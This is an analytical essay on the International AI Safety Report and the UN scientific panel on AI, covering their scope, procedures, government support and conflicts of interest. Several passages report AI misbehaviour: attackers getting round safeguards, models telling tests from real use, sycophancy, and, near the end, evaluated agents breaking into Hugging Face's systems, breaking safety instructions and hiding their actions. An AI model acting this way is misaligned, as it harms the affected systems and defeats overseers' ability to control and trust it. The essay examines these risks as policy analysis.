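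Two shorter reports followed that autumn. The first Key Update, on capabilities and what they meant for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025 with the backing of "over 30 countries and international organisations", according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second, on 25 November, dealt with managing risks. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, one of the update's main findings was that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, but nobody yet knew how well the frameworks worked. The update, part of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) series, also found that sophisticated attackers could get round models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

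The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026. It again had more than 100 contributors and runs to 220 pages, with 1,451 references. The biggest change was a narrower focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the new UN panel. They also added scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought the report a little closer to the rolling predictions Mulgan's group had wanted. No later edition or update seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

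A Commerce Department lawyer still represented the United States on the panel in July 2025, according to the member list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 report names 29 supporting countries, still including China but no longer the United States. Bengio said that US officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version.

Even the governments that remain commit to little by "backing" the report. They nominate someone to give technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A minister can therefore promote the report abroad and ignore it at home without contradicting anything the government has signed.

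### Four limits of the interim report

Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. They also identified four limits, which they saw as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project.

They thought the scope was narrow, because a report on general-purpose AI omits recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already affecting many people. Bengio's team has since narrowed it further. That is defensible if the UN panel covers what the report leaves out, but someone who reads only the Safety Report will now learn less about AI's present harms than they would have in 2025.

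The report also dealt only with risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits. The 2026 edition acknowledges uses in healthcare, research and education but remains almost entirely about risks, so the Irish objection would still apply.

Pouget and colleagues' third criticism was that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and that Britain had set the procedures alone. The number of countries has since fallen by one. The procedures have improved slightly, because the British page for the January 2025 report describes them as agreed between the chair and the advisory panel. The 2026 edition also had civil society reviewers from more places, among them the African Centre for Technology Studies, and the Quebec institute Mila now shares the secretariat with Britain's AI Security Institute. But reviewers cannot give the report the standing that another hundred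 governments would, and it still lacks the permanent home that Britain promised to look for.

The last of the four limits, and the most important for the report's quality, was the evidence it could use. The report drew only on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data or public comments. In 2026, 18 companies and other industry bodies reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff could correct mistakes and point to missing research, but they did not have to reveal test results.

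### How fast it can go

The reports have been produced very quickly by the IPCC's standards. The interim edition took six and a half months from commission to publication, and the two full reports came out about a year apart. The narrow subject and the freedom to cite work that had not been peer reviewed both helped, but the chair's final say probably helped most. Governments have held up the IPCC's timetable for more than two years, whereas the United States could withdraw its support from the Safety Report without delaying it.

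When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first Key Update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they wrote that the "field is advancing far too fast for a single annual report". Instead of waiting for the next full edition, they updated the parts that had changed most.

Even this approach can quickly fall behind. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two figures use different standards of reliability, so their ratio does not accurately measure progress, but anyone who relied on the February figure in December would badly underestimate what AI could do. A panel could fix this by updating a handful of such figures every month, which would not require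 a hundred experts.

More frequent reports would do less to improve the evidence on harm, because a panel cannot summarise studies that nobody has done. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks.

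### Evidence that companies keep

The interim report said that companies often denied independent auditors the access to models, data and methods needed for a rigorous assessment. Its own writers had no better access. Pouget and colleagues add that even when companies share data, competition and legal worries can affect what they share.

In the 2026 edition, some of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies. The edition also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The public knows of both findings largely because the companies chose to disclose them. The report could not have included similar findings that a company kept to itself.

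Even a panel with a company's complete files might be misled by the test results, and so might the company. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped that firms would share more with a trusted body even before any law required it, and that the panel could otherwise collect whatever was public. The Safety Report has shown that collecting public information works reasonably well. But it never asked companies to file confidential information, so nobody has properly tested whether they would share more voluntarily.

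Some governments got such information by another route. Sunak said in October 2023 that AI companies had given Britain privileged access to their models, and the institute that tests those models also hosts the report's secretariat. But the report's rules contain no procedure for using the institute's unpublished test results.

There is a political reason to keep the two apart. On the second day at Bletchley, ministers from all the countries, including China, discussed the report. In a separate session without China, nine AI companies agreed to let the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia help test their next models before release. Clifford told MPs that such "quite intrusive" testing required countries with shared values and a history of security cooperation. An American company would presumably be reluctant to give its most sensitive results to a panel with a Chinese nominee,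 and the US government might not allow it. IPAIS was meant to have both a worldwide membership and detailed information from companies, but the proposal never explained how the panel would get that information without giving up some of its worldwide membership.

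## The United Nations panel, from recommendation to first reports

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which António Guterres had convened, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report's first recommendation was an international scientific panel on AI. The body had looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. A UN panel could at least give those 118 governments some part in an assessment of AI.

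The advisory body listed the IPCC, IPBES and UNSCEAR as precedents, but wrote that none was perfectly suited to AI and that they "should not be replicated directly". The new panel would publish an annual report, a quarterly digest on how AI could help achieve the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged.

Later that month the General Assembly agreed in principle to create a panel, as part of a digital policy agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Governments took eleven months to settle the terms. On 26 August 2025 they adopted resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

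| | UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence | UN General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 to 50 experts at first | 40 experts |
| Main report | One a year | One a year |
| Other reports | Quarterly digests, plus ad hoc reports on new risks | Thematic briefs, if the panel thinks them necessary |
| Military AI | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Support | A new UN AI office and UN agencies | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary donations |
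| Duration | Three to five years at first | Three-year terms, with a possible decision on the panel's future at the 82nd session |
| Government approval of the text | None | None |

Making the shorter reports optional had little effect, because the panel can still publish as many as it likes. The limit to civilian uses matters more, because it prevents the panel from assessing autonomous weapons. The panel has interpreted the limit as also excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where these concern the military.

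The Assembly also gave the panel no new budget. The advisory body had wanted a new office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel, but the Assembly asked Guterres to find staff within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate. The panel would therefore need donors, although it was supposed to be independent.

The resolution does not let governments approve or change the panel's reports. They appoint its members and can question the co-chairs at the Assembly up to twice a year. When they review the Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, they may also decide whether the panel continues.

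### How much say governments should have

Some researchers had wanted governments to have much more influence. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years on AI's benefits and risks, which scientists would write with member states, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a second report every year, only on the risks of advanced AI, and it would have a permanent host outside the UN.

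They argued that including more countries slows the work, and that relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest facts, which companies hold. They also valued the negotiation because the officials who took part would go on to work on AI policy elsewhere. They warned that a purely scientific panel at the UN might dilute the content on risk and still not gain the legitimacy that comes from involving all the UN's members.

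None of the three hosts they considered for the second report was ideal. The network of national AI safety institutes had few members, the OECD's members are mostly rich countries, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, lacked secure funding. They conceded that even the IPCC model might be too ambitious for the UN, and that a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most viable option if the world could have only one.

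Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine speed and government involvement in one body. They were responding to a UN draft of March 2025, which had two tiers: an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the Assembly, and an expert committee of 20. They proposed replacing the 40 people with a council of 40 states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the annual report, and the council could then change its wording by a two-thirds vote. A state that lost the vote could add a footnote of dissent.

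With 40 states on the council, 27 would have had to agree to overrule the scientists, whereas in the IPCC one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. The council would also have needed a two-thirds vote to approve the report as a whole, so 14 states could have blocked it. Morse and colleagues argued that governments would publicise and use a report they had endorsed, and that similar councils already oversee technical work on civil aviation and nuclear energy.

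The Assembly chose neither design. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Oweke, does not discuss the two plans but explains why a council of states had little chance. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration and more involvement in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The two sides could not agree on much detail, so they settled for a vague resolution.

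As a result, the panel started without rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to work this out themselves, while leading 40 people who mostly meet online and, according to Oweke, mostly do not know the UN well. The panel also had no secretariat of its own. Oweke reports that governments preferred to draw on many UN agencies rather than give that job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two agencies, the ITU and UNESCO.

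There are good reasons to keep governments away from the text, and Pouget and colleagues give many of them in arguing for their second report. Independent authors can work faster, deal directly with companies and judge a source by its scientific quality. They can also publish forecasts, which governments are especially likely to politicise because nobody can yet prove them wrong. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions about climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

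American policy has since strengthened that case. Because the panel does not need consensus among governments, the United States can ignore its first report but could not have delayed or stopped it.

The drawback is that no ministry has to study the panel's drafts. The *International AI Safety Report* also leaves the final text to its chair, so there are now two reports like the independent one that Pouget and colleagues wanted, both with Yoshua Bengio in a leading role. Nobody is producing the slow report that governments would help to write.

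### The vote of February 2026

Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the experts was Russian. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

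Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

The charge of overreach is weak against the panel itself, which can only summarise research and may not prescribe policy. It has more force against the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting created by the same resolution, where the panel presents its report. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body", but its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss, because outsiders could not see why these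 40 candidates had been chosen, although the UN had held an open call and three of its agencies had reviewed the candidates.

The members include two Americans, both academics, and two Chinese experts. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Some members work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

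### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, just under 20 weeks after the vote. Its seven domains are:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
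- governance and reliability

Its central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Such scores are becoming harder to interpret, because a model's training data may include the answers. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly receive the results that companies choose to share.

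The panel also stressed how few people control the technology. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. AI serves most of the world's more than 7,000 languages poorly or not at all, sometimes with dangerous results. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, for one patient, intravenous antibiotics into insecticides.

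The panel reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It took this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the two studies may have measured different things, and elsewhere the panel wrote that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

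The report's section on gaps in the evidence lists seven areas in which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps non-state groups to make biological weapons, and whether existing rules on AI work. This section may be the most useful part of the report for research funders.

The rest of the report is less careful about uncertainty. The panel has no fixed vocabulary for certainty like the IPCC's, so readers cannot tell how much more confident it is in one finding than in another. They also cannot see who disagreed. The panel calls the text a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point.

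In places the panel also came close to prescribing policy. It wrote that AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, are "a step change that demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. An IPCC author would probably have had to write only that such incentives could reduce certain harms. The panel had no government delegates in the room to object to its wording.

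The panel calls this report preliminary and promises its first comprehensive one in 2027. That report will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments may therefore have only one full report to judge when they consider the panel's future.

### A brief within weeks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

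The announcement dates the incident only to "this summer", so the brief appeared at most 16 weeks after it, counting from 1 June. The gap was at least three weeks, because the brief cites an August report on the incident by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An IPCC cycle takes roughly five to seven years.

The comparison is too favorable to the panel, since a brief on one incident takes far less work than a survey of climate science. Oweke points out that briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" in time for the week when world leaders gather at the UN. The preliminary report is a fairer comparison because it covers a very broad subject, and its authors still finished it in about a thirteenth the length of the shortest IPCC cycle.

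According to the brief, people can lose control of an AI system when it has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that lets it do so. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's first explanation for the incident was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

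The panel handled uncertainty better here than in July. It separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control. It added that this uncertainty was not evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

The brief was useful to diplomats because it came out quickly. Two days after its release, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

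### Conflicts of interest

During the negotiations, governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Oweke counts four of the 40 members who work mainly for large American technology firms. The Assembly's only numerical limit is that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so two could work for the same company. Morse and colleagues proposed barring anyone with direct ties to industry from their expert committee, but allowing up to three such people in each of four working groups.

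The panel's July press release describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This is an odd description, because four of the 40 members draw a salary from companies whose products they assess, although they serve in a personal capacity and cannot outvote the other 36.

Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, and members must keep doing so, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel's report contains no declarations of members' interests. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is rooted in technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence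 of capture. They want published declarations and a standing committee on conflicts, and they want donations pooled so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report.

Neither the critics nor their publisher is entirely detached. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which ran the article, has also received money from Omidyar. The article discloses both facts, and the critics want roughly the same kind of disclosure from the panel.

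The accusations became more specific in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The UN's general defence is that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. This addresses concerns about interference by UN officials, but not the interests of the members or the donors.

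None of this shows that money changed a finding, and a company would be unlikely to commission a report warning that safeguards cannot keep up. But the panel cannot rule out that money had an effect. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would not delay its reports.

### Who is to blame for what an agent does

Other critics accept the panel's good faith but dispute how it describes AI. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) compares official definitions of AI since 2019. The OECD's first definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the panel's describes AI systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio thinks such language hides the companies that make the choices. One example is the statement that chatbots "developed sycophancy", when developers had trained them in ways that rewarded flattery.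 The IPCC, by contrast, states in every report that human activity is warming the planet.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a similar complaint about the September brief. In their view, OpenAI's system did what its makers had built it to do, and the real failure was in corporate oversight. They would rely on established liability law, which doesn't require agreement about catastrophic risk. The panel had discussed liability in the brief but noted that it would be hard to prove causation and decide what counts as reasonable care.

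The critics are right about some of the language. The panel said that words like "goal" and "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind, but then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of their group. However, corporate negligence and misaligned training can both be present. If a court made OpenAI pay for the damage, the company would have a strong reason to prevent a repeat, but its engineers would still need to know why the agents had broken their instructions.

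Tucker and colleagues also complained in their July article that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first. The complaint fits the press release, in which Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm, better than it fits the report. One of the report's eight headline findings is about AI agents, and most of the others concern concentrated power, unequal access, false information and human rights.
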